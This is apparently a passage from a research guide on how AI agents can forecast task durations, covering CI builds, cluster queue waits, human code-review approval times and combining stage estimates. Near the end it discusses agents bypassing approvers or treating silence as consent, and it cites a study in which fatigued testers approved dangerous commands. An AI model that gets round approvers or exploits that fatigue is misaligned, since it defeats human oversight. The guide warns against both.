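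The study doesn't test forecasts in minutes or compare the model with simply repeating the last duration. The median duration of the last few builds of the same workflow and branch is therefore a sensible starting point for an agent, though there is no direct evidence that it beats more complex methods. The same data give a rough idea of this estimate's uncertainty. Over five recent builds, the standard deviation of the logarithm of duration averaged 0.39 for ordinary builds and 0.78 for long ones. If durations follow a bell curve on the log scale (and the logarithms are natural), the time by which 90% of builds finish is about 1.6 times the median for ordinary builds and 2.7 times for long ones.

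An agent should also track successful and failed builds separately, because a failed build may stop early. Of the longest builds, 39% failed. To forecast the time until the tests pass, the agent needs the duration of successful builds and a separate estimate of the chance of failure.

GitHub reports the average time builds spend queued before they run, and its API shows whether a build is still queued. If the agent can also count the builds ahead, it can estimate its wait by averaging past waits that began with a queue of similar length. The call-centre simulations suggest that this estimate is hard to improve on, but no comparable test on CI machines is available.

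### How a cluster scheduler estimates a start time

An agent that trains models or runs simulations may need a shared computing cluster. The agent requests a number of processors and a time limit, and a batch scheduler holds the job until enough processors are free. Slurm, one such scheduler, can show a job's expected start time with `squeue --start`.

The *Scheduling Configuration Guide* from SchedMD, which develops Slurm, explains how the scheduler calculates this time. The scheduler first estimates when running jobs will end from their time limits, then takes the waiting jobs in order of priority and reserves machines for each at the earliest possible time. A job can start ahead of higher-priority jobs if it doesn't delay any of their expected start times. This is called backfilling, and it uses machines that would otherwise stand idle.

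Suppose a cluster has four machines. Job A is using three of them and has six hours left before its limit. Job B has a 12-hour limit and needs all four machines, so it is expected to start in six hours. An agent now submits job C, which needs one machine. With a five-hour limit, job C can start immediately on the idle machine. With an eight-hour limit, it might delay job B, so it is expected to start after job B ends, in 18 hours.

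If job A finishes after one hour and job B runs for only two, job C starts after three hours instead of 18. But if someone submits an urgent ten-hour job that needs all four machines, the estimate rises to 28 hours. MSU ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled*, a guide to Michigan State University's cluster, warns that the estimate can change each time the backfill scheduler runs, every 30 seconds by default.

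By default, Slurm also looks only one day ahead and considers 100 jobs in each backfill cycle, so a job far down a long queue may have no estimate.

As the example shows, the time limit an agent sets for a job affects how long the job waits. A shorter limit makes backfilling more likely, but the scheduler stops the job if it exceeds the limit. The agent would then have to queue again and might lose its results.

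### How wrong the time limits and start times are

Users rarely give accurate time limits for their jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) examined 7,399 jobs submitted to a university's cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) over ten days in autumn 2024. Only about a fifth of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual run time. About a third of jobs ran until they hit their limit, though some were meant to.

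The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several, even though the cluster used only 29% of its GPUs' computing capacity on average. The scheduler reserves whole GPUs for each job, however little the job uses them, so the wait depends on the share of GPUs reserved. An agent that looked instead at how much of the GPUs' capacity was in use would expect almost no queue.

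*Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026), a review of research on supercomputers, describes inflated time limits as one of the main obstacles to predicting waits. In *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022), Brown, Gibb and colleagues studied the problem on two British machines. Time limits averaged about eight times the actual running time on ARCHER2, the national supercomputer, and six times on Cirrus, which runs smaller jobs. For two weeks, the researchers compared Slurm's first estimate of every job's start time with the actual start. They also trained models on older job records.

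| Machine and method | Within 10 min | Within 1 hour | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2, Slurm's first estimate | 20% | 58% | 95% |
| ARCHER2, ten similar past jobs | 41% | 62% | 93% |
| ARCHER2, boosted trees | 59% | 80% | 98% |
| Cirrus, Slurm's first estimate | 1% | 4% | 78% |
| Cirrus, ten similar past jobs | 65% | 80% | 98% |
| Cirrus, boosted trees | 78% | 86% | 99% |

On Cirrus, 96% of jobs started earlier than Slurm first estimated, as one would expect when most jobs finish long before their time limits, but on ARCHER2 the figure was 60%. An agent that reports the scheduler's estimate will usually overstate the wait, but the estimate is not a reliable upper bound.

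Averaging the waits of ten similar past jobs is much simpler than simulating the scheduler. In this version, jobs were matched by number of machines, time limit, hour and day of the week. The boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, also used the current state of the queue. Because nobody knew how long the jobs already in the queue would run, Brown and colleagues drew possible running times at random from past ratios of actual to requested time. They repeated this 100 times for each prediction and averaged the results. The spread of those results also indicates how uncertain the prediction is, which a single estimate from Slurm does not.

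The results for Cirrus look better than they are. About 60% of its jobs started within ten seconds, so an agent that always answered "immediately" would have been within ten minutes at least 60% of the time. Averaging similar jobs raised that share only to 65%. The researchers also tested on every fifth day, so the models' training data included days after the ones they had to predict. An agent forecasting tomorrow's queue won't have data from later days.

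A similar problem may affect *Hyperion* (2026), which describes a cluster that shows users predicted waiting and running times when they submit a job. The model for waits explained 87% of the variation when its inputs included the submission time, but only 33% without it. Jobs submitted at about the same time often have similar waits, so a model that has seen some of an afternoon's jobs can predict the others well. That is weaker evidence that it can predict waits on a future afternoon.

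### Bounding a wait from past waits

To plan around a cluster job, a user needs to know how long the wait could plausibly be. *QBETS* (Nurmi, Brevik and Wolski, 2007) describes a method that calculates an upper bound on the wait directly from past waits. The method doesn't require information about the scheduler's rules or how long other jobs will run.

The method gives an upper bound on the 95th percentile of waits, with 95% confidence. If an agent calculated many such bounds from independent histories, at least 95% of them would be at or above the true percentile.

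Each past wait has a 95% chance of being shorter than the true percentile. If *n* past waits are independent, the chance that all of them are shorter is $0.95^n$. In that case, even the longest past wait is too short to serve as a bound. To keep the chance of this below 5%, the agent needs

$$0.95^n < 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

With 58 past waits, the chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. An agent therefore needs at least 59 past waits, and with exactly 59 it must use the longest one as its bound. With 93 waits, it can use the second longest, which makes the bound less dependent on one extreme day.

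The same calculation shows how much history an agent needs for other forecasts:

| Quantile to bound with 95% confidence | Minimum number of past waits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 11 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

An agent with 20 comparable waits can bound the time within which 75% of such waits end, but those 20 alone are too few to do the same for 90%. Adding waits from less similar jobs would give it more data, but the estimate might then describe the wrong queue.

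Since queues change, Nurmi and colleagues added three features to this calculation. If three waits in a row exceed the estimated 95th percentile, the method discards older history, because this would happen only once in 8,000 times if waits were independent. If successive waits are correlated, it requires a longer run. It also groups jobs by characteristics such as requested time, since short jobs are easier to backfill. Finally, it stops forecasting when the scheduler has been inactive for an unusually long time, which may mean that the machine is down.

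The researchers replayed the records of about 1.4 million jobs from 11 supercomputers, letting the method learn from each wait only after it had ended. They counted a method as correct for a queue if at least 95% of jobs started within its bounds. The basic calculation was correct for 6 of the 25 queues, and the version with the added features was correct for 22. A competing method that assumed a particular shape for the distribution was correct for 23, but its bounds were looser on all 21 queues where both it and the full version were correct.

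QBETS did worst on a queue at a research cluster called Dante, where only 80% of jobs started within their bounds. Waits there often rose suddenly, and QBETS didn't add a long wait to its history until the wait was over. By then, many other jobs had received bounds that were too short. An agent could reduce this problem by also looking at jobs that are still waiting. If several have already waited longer than the bound, the bound is out of date.

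On these supercomputers, the most recent wait was a poor guide to the next one. Nurmi and colleagues found that the correlation between them was typically about 0.1. At that correlation, using the formula to mix the latest wait with the long-run average reduces the mean squared error by only 1% compared with using the average alone. Jobs of different sizes and priorities don't start in the order they arrived, so one job's wait is a much weaker guide to the next job's than it would be in a first-come, first-served queue.

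### When one user submits many jobs

Jobs from the same user can have closely related waits. Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, studied two weeks of jobs on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. They looked for bursts of same-size jobs that one user submitted to the same part of the machine within five minutes. Fewer than 150 bursts, each with more than 100 jobs, contained 50% to 60% of all jobs.

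More than 40% of jobs were in bursts where a job's wait had a correlation above 0.8 with its place in the burst. The researchers attribute this to a rule that stops one user from taking over the machine, but they inferred the rule from the waits rather than finding it in the scheduler's settings. About half the jobs outside these bursts waited less than 45 seconds.

An agent that submits 100 experiments at once should forecast later start times for those further back in the queue. If the tenth starts after 30 minutes and the twentieth after an hour, then at that rate the hundredth would start after about five hours. The agent can improve this estimate as more jobs start. If the user needs only a few results to make a decision, the agent should submit those experiments first.

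Bursts also weaken a bound that relies on waits being independent. A history of 59 waits from one burst mostly shows how the scheduler handled one user on one day, so the agent should first group jobs by burst and check how many separate occasions the history covers. Even then, past waits may not be a good guide. One group of GPUs on Jean Zay had very short waits in October 2025 and much longer ones in March 2026.

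### Recent waits on a small cluster

On a small cluster where all jobs are alike, recent waits can be a better guide than a queueing formula. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, ran artificial jobs on a test cluster and compared a moving average of recent waits with a version of the Erlang C formula. The average weighted each new wait at 30% and the previous average at 70%. At about 90% utilisation, its mean error was 6.8 seconds, compared with 18.2 seconds for the formula. The experiment used only 64 jobs of about 15 seconds each, so it is weak evidence about waits of hours.

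The formula is still useful when there is no history, such as when a company is about to add a new kind of job, but it needs the right number of servers. In another of Kunkerkar's tests, the cluster had enough processors for eight jobs but enough memory for only four. The formula gave a predicted wait of almost zero with eight servers and 3.2 seconds with four. The actual mean was 2.4 seconds.

Before forecasting a cluster wait, an agent should look up which resource is scarce, how many similar jobs are waiting, and how long such jobs have waited before, which `sacct` reports on Slurm. If there are enough separate past waits, the agent can use their median as its 50% forecast and calculate a cautious upper bound with QBETS. It can also check the scheduler's estimated start time, mainly for signs that something has changed since those earlier jobs ran.

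## How long do people take to approve an agent's work?

People often accept agent-written code within a few hours, but some changes wait more than a week and others are never accepted. The best evidence comes from the records of public software projects and one company. There is much less evidence about the shorter waits mid-task, when an agent asks permission to run a command. None of these studies had agents forecast the wait, so the case for any particular forecasting method is based on the records and arithmetic.

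### Idle time in coding sessions

The AgentSysBench paper by Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions from one day's use of a coding agent. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools, and 70% of sessions spent less than half. Most idle gaps lasted one to ten minutes, though some lasted overnight.

Only some of these gaps are approval times. A session goes idle when the agent is waiting for another agent it started, or when the user has no further request. A user who has read the answer and gone home can leave the same gap as one who hasn't noticed a permission prompt. A 24-hour trace also can't show a gap that lasts a whole weekend.

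In the developer logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, gaps before the user's next message took up 92.3% of session time. Capping each gap at one hour lowers the share to 64.3%, so much of the idle time comes from a few long absences rather than slow replies.

### Permission in the middle of a task

The same logs give some indirect evidence about permission prompts. For 253,391 tool calls, Zhu and colleagues measured the delay left out of Codex's reported running time. This delay includes any wait for permission, and it was 0.13 seconds at the median and ten seconds at the 99th percentile. These developers either rarely had to approve a command or usually answered at once. The logs don't show which, so an agent can't use them to estimate how long it will wait when a command does need approval.

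Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped itself, 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to clarify a request (13%) or to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). An agent that allowed only for formal approvals in its time estimate would therefore leave out most of its waits for the user. These rates vary between groups of users, however. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents stopped to ask much less often than Anthropic had reported.

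The number of prompts also depends on the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agent should check which mode it is in before it forecasts. If each prompt has a 1% chance of appearing while the user is away, a task with 20 prompts has an 18% chance of at least one such delay, compared with 1% for a task with one prompt.

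Users can also reject what the agent submits, which adds both working time and another wait. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. If users rejected revised plans at the same rate, 39% of tasks would need a second plan and 15% would need a third.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for the user to answer an approval prompt. If the user leaves at 17:00 and a prompt appears at 17:05, the agent may do nothing until morning. The user knows more about this delay than the agent does, so a useful forecast would be "about 20 minutes of work, plus the time you take to approve two commands".

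### Review times in public projects

Finished code often needs approval too, and projects record when they approve it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of changes that coding agents submitted to public projects on GitHub, and compared 7,122 of those changes, all from popular projects, with 6,628 that people submitted to the same group of projects.

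| Author of the change | Accepted | Median time to acceptance | Median time to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | 27.6 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 93.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |

The figures for Cursor and Claude Code come from fewer than 150 changes each, and the acceptance times for these changes did not differ reliably from those for people's changes.

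Projects had rejected 21% of the changes from Codex, so there was no date by which a typical Codex change had a 90% chance of acceptance. An agent that promises such a date is ignoring the risk of rejection. It should forecast when a decision will come and state separately how likely approval is.

The medians also combine changes that the agent's user can accept alone with changes that somebody else has to review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined a later version of AIDev with 33,596 changes from 2,807 projects. Of the agent-written changes that projects accepted, 57.7% were accepted within six minutes. Accepted changes that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. An agent therefore needs to know which situation applies to its task.

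Waits have also grown. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 GitHub projects. The median time to acceptance for agent-written changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. For changes written by people, it rose from about five hours to eight. Over the same period, the share of accepted agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12%. More frequent review may explain much of the increase, although the records aren't enough to prove it. An agent that learned from 2025 data would underestimate the wait.

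The slowest decisions take far longer than the median. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. Accepted changes took a median of 1.2 hours, but a quarter took more than 16 hours and 6% took over a week. Rejections took a median of 24.3 hours, and 26% took over a week. Some of these rejections weren't made by a person, because the agent Devin closes its own changes after a week without activity.

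People's work can also wait a long time for approval. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) measured waits for all accepted changes, whoever wrote them, in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. In the most recent period, the median wait was about one day for vLLM and 15 hours for SGLang. The 90th percentile was 16.8 days for vLLM and 14.3 days for SGLang.

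### Review times inside a company

On GitHub, most agents' changes were merged faster than people's, but at one software company AI-written changes took longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company. It compared AI-written changes with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. After the company set a target of doubling output with AI, the AI-written changes waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer from that review to the final decision.

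The two results don't necessarily conflict. The GitHub medians include many changes that developers accepted from their own agents within minutes, and they aren't adjusted for author or size of change. The changes the company labels as AI-written may be more complex than its others. Neither result shows that reviewers in general are faster or slower with agents' code.

The number of changes at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so reviewers had more to do. The 90th percentile of the total time from the first saved version of the code to its acceptance peaked at about 66 hours in 2025. For changes that a person commented on, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

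The overall figure fell in 2026 mainly because the share of changes that a person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%. An agent that used the company-wide average would therefore underestimate the wait for a change that someone has to read carefully.

### Why some answers take days

A reviewer may leave a change for days even if it takes only ten minutes to read. In 2005, the physicist Albert-László Barabási proposed that such delays arise because people do high-priority tasks first. In his model, a person keeps a list of tasks with random priorities and nearly always does the one with the highest priority next. High-priority tasks get done almost at once, but because new tasks keep arriving, a low-priority one may wait while the person does hundreds of others.

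Waits in the model follow a power law, with the probability density of a wait of length *t* proportional to 1/*t*, so as many waits last between 10 and 100 minutes as between 100 and 1,000. Barabási reported a similar pattern in the times people took to answer email.

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral soon disputed this fit. They argued that the power law came from how Barabási analysed the data, and that a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale) described the email better. In 2008, Malmgren and other colleagues showed that daily and weekly routines, together with bursts of activity, could produce the long gaps between emails without people ranking tasks by priority.

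The choice of curve has little effect on a 50% or 90% forecast but a large effect on forecasts above 90%. If waits follow Barabási's power law between one minute and 10,000 minutes (about a week), the median is 100 minutes and 90% of waits end within 66 hours. A lognormal curve can match both numbers, but its 99% time is 56 days, compared with six days for the power law. An agent with a short history can't tell which curve is right, so it shouldn't offer a 99% time for a person's answer.

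Data on agents provide some support for both explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, but they took longer to respond. They may have been putting routine changes last, as Barabási's model would suggest, but a growing backlog or a change in when agents submitted work could also have slowed their responses.

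The longest gaps in the logs from Zhu and colleagues seem to reflect people's daily routines. The median gap was 1.4 minutes and the 90th percentile was 20.6 minutes. A lognormal curve matching those two figures would put the 99th percentile at about three hours, but it was actually 13.9 hours, roughly the time between leaving work one evening and starting again the next morning. These gaps aren't approval times, but the people who leave them also approve agents' work.

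### The hour of submission

To allow for nights and weekends, an agent can measure past waits in working hours and convert the forecast back to clock time. Let *H*(*s*, *t*) be the number of the approver's working hours between submission at time *s* and a later time *t*, and let *F*(*h*) be the share of past requests that the approver answered within *h* working hours. Then

$$P(\text{answer by } t) = F\big(H(s,t)\big)$$

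Suppose that an approver works from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and is equally likely to answer in any working minute, with an average wait of two working hours. In that case, $F(h) = 1 - e^{-h/2}$, so half of requests get an answer within 83 working minutes and 90% within four hours and 36 minutes. The forecast then depends heavily on when the agent submits its work:

| Submitted | Chance of an answer that day | 50% forecast | 90% forecast |
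|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 97% | Monday 11:23 | Monday 14:36 |
| Friday 14:00 | 78% | Friday 15:23 | Monday 10:36 |
| Friday 16:00 | 39% | Monday 9:23 | Monday 12:36 |
| Friday 20:00 | 0% | Monday 10:23 | Monday 13:36 |

Moving the submission from 14:00 to 16:00 on Friday delays the 50% forecast by almost three days but the 90% forecast by only two hours. So if the agent expects to finish its own work at 14:00 but needs until 16:00, the user will probably get the answer on Monday instead of Friday.

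The agent should go by the approver's local time. At 16:00 in London it is usually 17:00 in Berlin and 11:00 in New York, so a colleague in New York may still answer that day when one in Berlin has already stopped work. But some people answer at night, and volunteers on public projects may do most of their reviewing at weekends, so the agent should use the hours when the approver actually responds if it has legitimate access to that information.

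### What an agent can find out

An agent can often check the project's rules to see who has to approve a change, and otherwise it can ask the user. It should also find out how many approvals it needs. If two people each have a 60% chance of approving today, independently of each other, the chance of getting approval today is 84% if one approval is enough and 36% if both are needed. The 84% could be too high, because each person may leave the job to the other.

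Past waits in the same project are a good starting point for an estimate. Russo compared waits in 280 projects that received changes from both agents and people, allowing for the size of the change and some features of the project. Differences between projects accounted for 30% of the variation in waits for agents' changes and 17% for people's. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long for agents' changes and 2.2 times as long for people's.

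Most of the uncertainty remains even when the agent knows the project. If waits of several hours are lognormally distributed, then by Russo's figures the time by which 90% of them have ended is about 11 times the median across projects and about eight times the median within a single project. An agent that knows the project and expects a median wait of three hours should therefore give a 90% time of about a day, before adjusting for weekends or anything more it knows about the approver.

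The agent also has to measure the right interval:

- Developers sometimes open a change for review before it is ready. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, warns that the time from opening to first approval there includes some of the work. Copilot also opens its changes early and, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates*, takes a median of 12.8 minutes to finish the job.
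- The first reviewer may be another AI system. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI reviewers typically responded within one to five minutes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agent-written changes with a review had reviews only from other agents. Counting these as human answers would make the forecast far too short.
- Requests that are still open belong in the history as well. When Russo stopped the clock for people's changes at the end of the AIDev data instead of following them for another 11 months, 8% of the decisions dropped out. The variance of waits within projects, on the log scale, fell by a quarter.

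If the approver is available, the simplest way to estimate the wait is to ask when they expect to look at the change. An answer like "after my meeting at 13:30" is more informative than an average of past waits. Asking once is a small interruption, but repeated questions would add to the workload that makes reviewers slow.

Keeping a history of a named person's response times can intrude on their privacy. It shows when they start work, take breaks and are away, and a manager could use it to judge their performance. Removing names may not help much in a small team. Zhu and colleagues replaced user names with pseudonyms before releasing their logs but kept the timestamps, and teammates could probably recognise one another from similar records. A safer choice is to store only the length of each wait, in working hours, for the project as a whole. The agent's estimates would be less accurate,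 but it could still learn how long approvals on the project tend to take. Approvers who want better forecasts can choose to share their work schedules.

Even when an agent expects a long wait, it should not bypass the approver by switching to an action that needs no permission, choosing whoever approves fastest, or treating silence as consent. It can submit finished work earlier, explain the change clearly, and tell the user when the approver is likely to be away. The user can then decide whether to wait or ask another authorised person.

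Pressing reviewers for quick answers can also make their approval worthless. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

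## How should the parts be combined into one forecast and revised?

An agent should give each stage of a task a range of possible durations with probabilities, combine those ranges, and then choose which times to report. If it adds up one typical duration per stage instead, it will usually promise the result too early. The rules for combining the ranges come from probability theory. The evidence for basing the ranges on past cases comes mainly from construction projects, and no test of the whole procedure with AI agents is available.

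### From stages to a total

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything that has to happen before the user gets the result, including waits for machines and people, and note which stages can overlap.
2. Give each stage a distribution of durations, using past cases and anything the agent can see now, such as the length of a queue.
3. Add up stages that follow one another. Where stages run in parallel, take the longest.
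4. Allow for failures that send the task back to an earlier stage.
5. Report two or three quantiles of the total, and recalculate them when the agent learns something new.

Suppose that a fix needs 20 minutes of work. CI then takes 20 minutes in 60% of cases and 80 minutes in the other 40%, including any queue. Approval takes 30 minutes (60%), 240 minutes (30%) or 960 minutes (10%). These figures are invented, and a real history would contain many more values, but they are simple enough to combine by hand. If the speed of CI has no bearing on the speed of approval, the agent can multiply their probabilities:

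| CI | Approval | Total | Probability | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 30 min | 70 min | 36% | 36% |
| 80 min | 30 min | 130 min | 24% | 60% |
| 20 min | 240 min | 280 min | 18% | 78% |
| 80 min | 240 min | 340 min | 12% | 90% |
| 20 min | 960 min | 1,000 min | 6% | 96% |
| 80 min | 960 min | 1,060 min | 4% | 100% |

The median total is 130 minutes and the 90th percentile is 340. The mean is 20 + 44 + 186 = 250 minutes.

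An agent that added the medians of the stages would forecast 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 minutes, but the task would take longer 64% of the time. CI and approval each have a 60% chance of being quick, and the forecast holds only if both are. With five such waits in a row, the chance that all of them are quick is 8%. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes the same problem in construction. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather, and the chance of at least one such problem can be large even if each is unlikely.

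Adding up cautious estimates for each stage makes the total too cautious. The stages' 75% quantiles sum to 20 + 80 + 240 = 340 minutes, which is the 90% quantile of the total, because the stages are seldom all slow at once. Means do add up correctly, but the mean total of 250 minutes isn't close to any likely outcome.

The calculation also shows that the approval stage deserves more attention. When stages are independent, their variances add, and here approval contributes 99% of the total, so a better estimate of the agent's own work would hardly narrow the forecast. If the approver promises to answer within half an hour and keeps the promise, the worst case falls from almost 18 hours to 130 minutes.

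With longer histories, the agent can use a short program to combine the stages. The program draws one past duration for each stage, combines them, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then sorts the totals and takes the 5,000th as the 50% forecast and the 9,000th as the 90% forecast. With that many draws, random error in the simulation will usually shift the 90% forecast by less than one percentage point. But more draws can't make up for a short history. An agent needs at least 29 independent past waits to put a reliable upper bound on a 90% time.

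### Stages that overlap

Parallel stages finish when the slowest one does. If a change must pass two independent test pipelines, each with the durations in the example, both finish in 20 minutes only 36% of the time. The median for the pair is therefore 80 minutes, although the median for each is 20. If ten parallel jobs each have a 90% chance of finishing within 20 minutes, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

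Starting a wait earlier can still save time. If the agent asks for approval when it submits the change to CI, instead of after the tests pass, the total becomes 20 minutes plus the longer of the two waits:

| | Approval after CI | Approval during CI |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 130 min | 100 min |
| Mean | 250 min | 218 min |
| 90th percentile | 340 min | 260 min |

The approver may not want to read a change before it passes its tests, and if a test fails they may have to read the change twice. The agent should therefore follow the project's usual order for testing and review, and base its forecast on that order.

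### Stages that are slow together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the stages are independent. A busy release week can slow both the test machines and the reviewers, and a large change takes longer to write, test and read. If slow CI runs and slow approvals always coincided in the example, while each stage on its own had the same durations as before, 60% of tasks would take 70 minutes, 30% would take 340 and 10% would take 1,060.

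| | Independent stages | Slow together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 130 min | 70 min |
| Mean | 250 min | 250 min |
| 75th percentile | 280 min | 340 min |
| 90th percentile | 340 min | 340 min |
| Chance of more than five hours | 22% | 40% |

The mean stays the same, but long totals are almost twice as common. An agent that assumed independence would overestimate how long the typical task takes and underestimate the chance of a long delay.

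Outages are an extreme case. If the service that hosts the code goes down, it may delay the agent's submission, the tests and the message to the approver. Suppose an outage disrupts each of these stages in one task out of 20. An agent that treated the three risks as independent would expect all three in one task out of 8,000, but if a single outage causes them all, they occur together in one task out of 20.

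The simplest remedy is to draw whole past tasks in the simulation, so that the CI time and the approval time in each draw come from the same task. If there are too few complete records, the agent can calculate one forecast for normal conditions and one for an outage, then weight them by how likely an outage is. A status page may show whether an outage is under way. If one is, the agent should use records from past outages, including the time the queue took to clear afterwards.

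How long a stage takes can also depend on when the previous one ends. If CI finishes at 16:50 instead of 15:50, the approver may have gone home. In each draw, the simulation should therefore start every stage when the previous one ends and count the approver's wait in working hours.

### Failed attempts

In the example, the tests always pass. Suppose instead that a quarter of test runs fail, and that each failure adds ten minutes of work and another CI run. The mean total rises by only 18 minutes, but the chance of finishing within 130 minutes falls from 60% to 50%, and the chance of finishing within 340 minutes falls from 90% to 85%.

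If each pass succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier passes, the mean number of passes is 1/*p*, and the chance of success within *n* passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The value of *p* matters a lot, and agents estimate it poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 coding tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. They then asked separate agents, built on the same models, how likely each attempt was to succeed. These agents could read the code but not run the tests.

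| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

If each pass takes 45 minutes, the gap between Gemini's 77% estimate and its 22% success rate has these consequences:

| Chance of success per pass | Mean time | 50% forecast | 90% forecast |
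|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 58 min | 45 min | 90 min |
| 22% | 205 min | 135 min | 450 min |

An agent forecasting at the start would have to use its estimate from before the attempt. If that estimate were 99%, the agent would expect to need a single pass and would promise a result in 45 minutes.

The agent should instead take *p* from a log of how often similar attempts succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction based on the outcomes made GPT-5.2 Codex's post-attempt estimates almost perfectly calibrated. But the estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. Given one of each, the model rated the success higher only 58% of the time. Most corrected estimates would therefore be close to the average success rate, which a log already shows.

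Changes in an agent's confidence during a task are no more dependable. When the same researchers showed agents an unfinished attempt, confidence usually fell as the attempt progressed, but by about as much for attempts that later succeeded as for those that failed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call in their own coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

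Including past results in the prompt helped some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in turn, adding a dollar for each success and deducting a dollar for each failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs and earned more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and every model still predicted success more than half the time after nine jobs. Models released since both studies may judge themselves better.

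Real attempts aren't independent, either. An agent may do better on its next pass after reading the error message from a failed test, while a task that is too hard for it will fail every time. Suppose half of tasks have a 40% chance of success per pass and the other half have a 4% chance. The average is still 22%, but the mean time rises from 205 minutes to over ten hours because the hard tasks need 25 passes on average. The chance that the next pass succeeds is 18% after one failure and 11% after three. The log should therefore record success rates separately for first, second and later passes.

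An agent also needs a limit on the number of passes. With a limit of three and a 22% chance of success on each pass, it could tell the user that there is a 53% chance of a working fix within 135 minutes. It could add that if there is no fix by then, it will stop and report what it tried. A forecast that gave only a finishing time would leave out the 47% chance of no fix.

### Starting from similar cases

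Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between information about the case at hand and information about how similar cases turned out. People planning a project concentrate on the details of the case, so they neglect delays that the plan doesn't mention. Adding a safety margin rarely corrects this, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take.

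This became known as reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's story of a group writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable groups had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The group took eight years. Minutes before recalling this, the same member had given an estimate in the group's original range, without using what he knew about the other groups.

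To make a forecast this way, the agent chooses a class of similar past cases and looks at the spread of their durations. It then makes its own estimate for the new case and moves that estimate towards the middle of the class. How far it should move depends on how well its estimates have predicted the outcome before. Because durations are so skewed, it makes sense to do this on a log scale:

$$\hat{T} = M\left(\frac{E}{M}\right)^{r}$$

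Here *M* is the median of the class, *E* is the agent's own estimate and *r* is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes on the log scale (assuming estimates and outcomes are about equally spread out). For example, if similar fixes have a median of 40 minutes and the agent estimates 120, an *r* of 0.3 gives a forecast of 56 minutes. If *r* is 0, the agent should ignore its own estimate and forecast 40 minutes.

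Kahneman and Tversky also suggested comparing projects that have little in common by their percentage cost overruns. An agent can similarly record the ratio of actual to forecast time for its tasks. If they typically take half as long as it predicts, it should halve its next forecast. The ratio corrects errors in either direction, which is useful because agents mostly overestimate their own working time, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found, while plans for whole projects tend to be too short.

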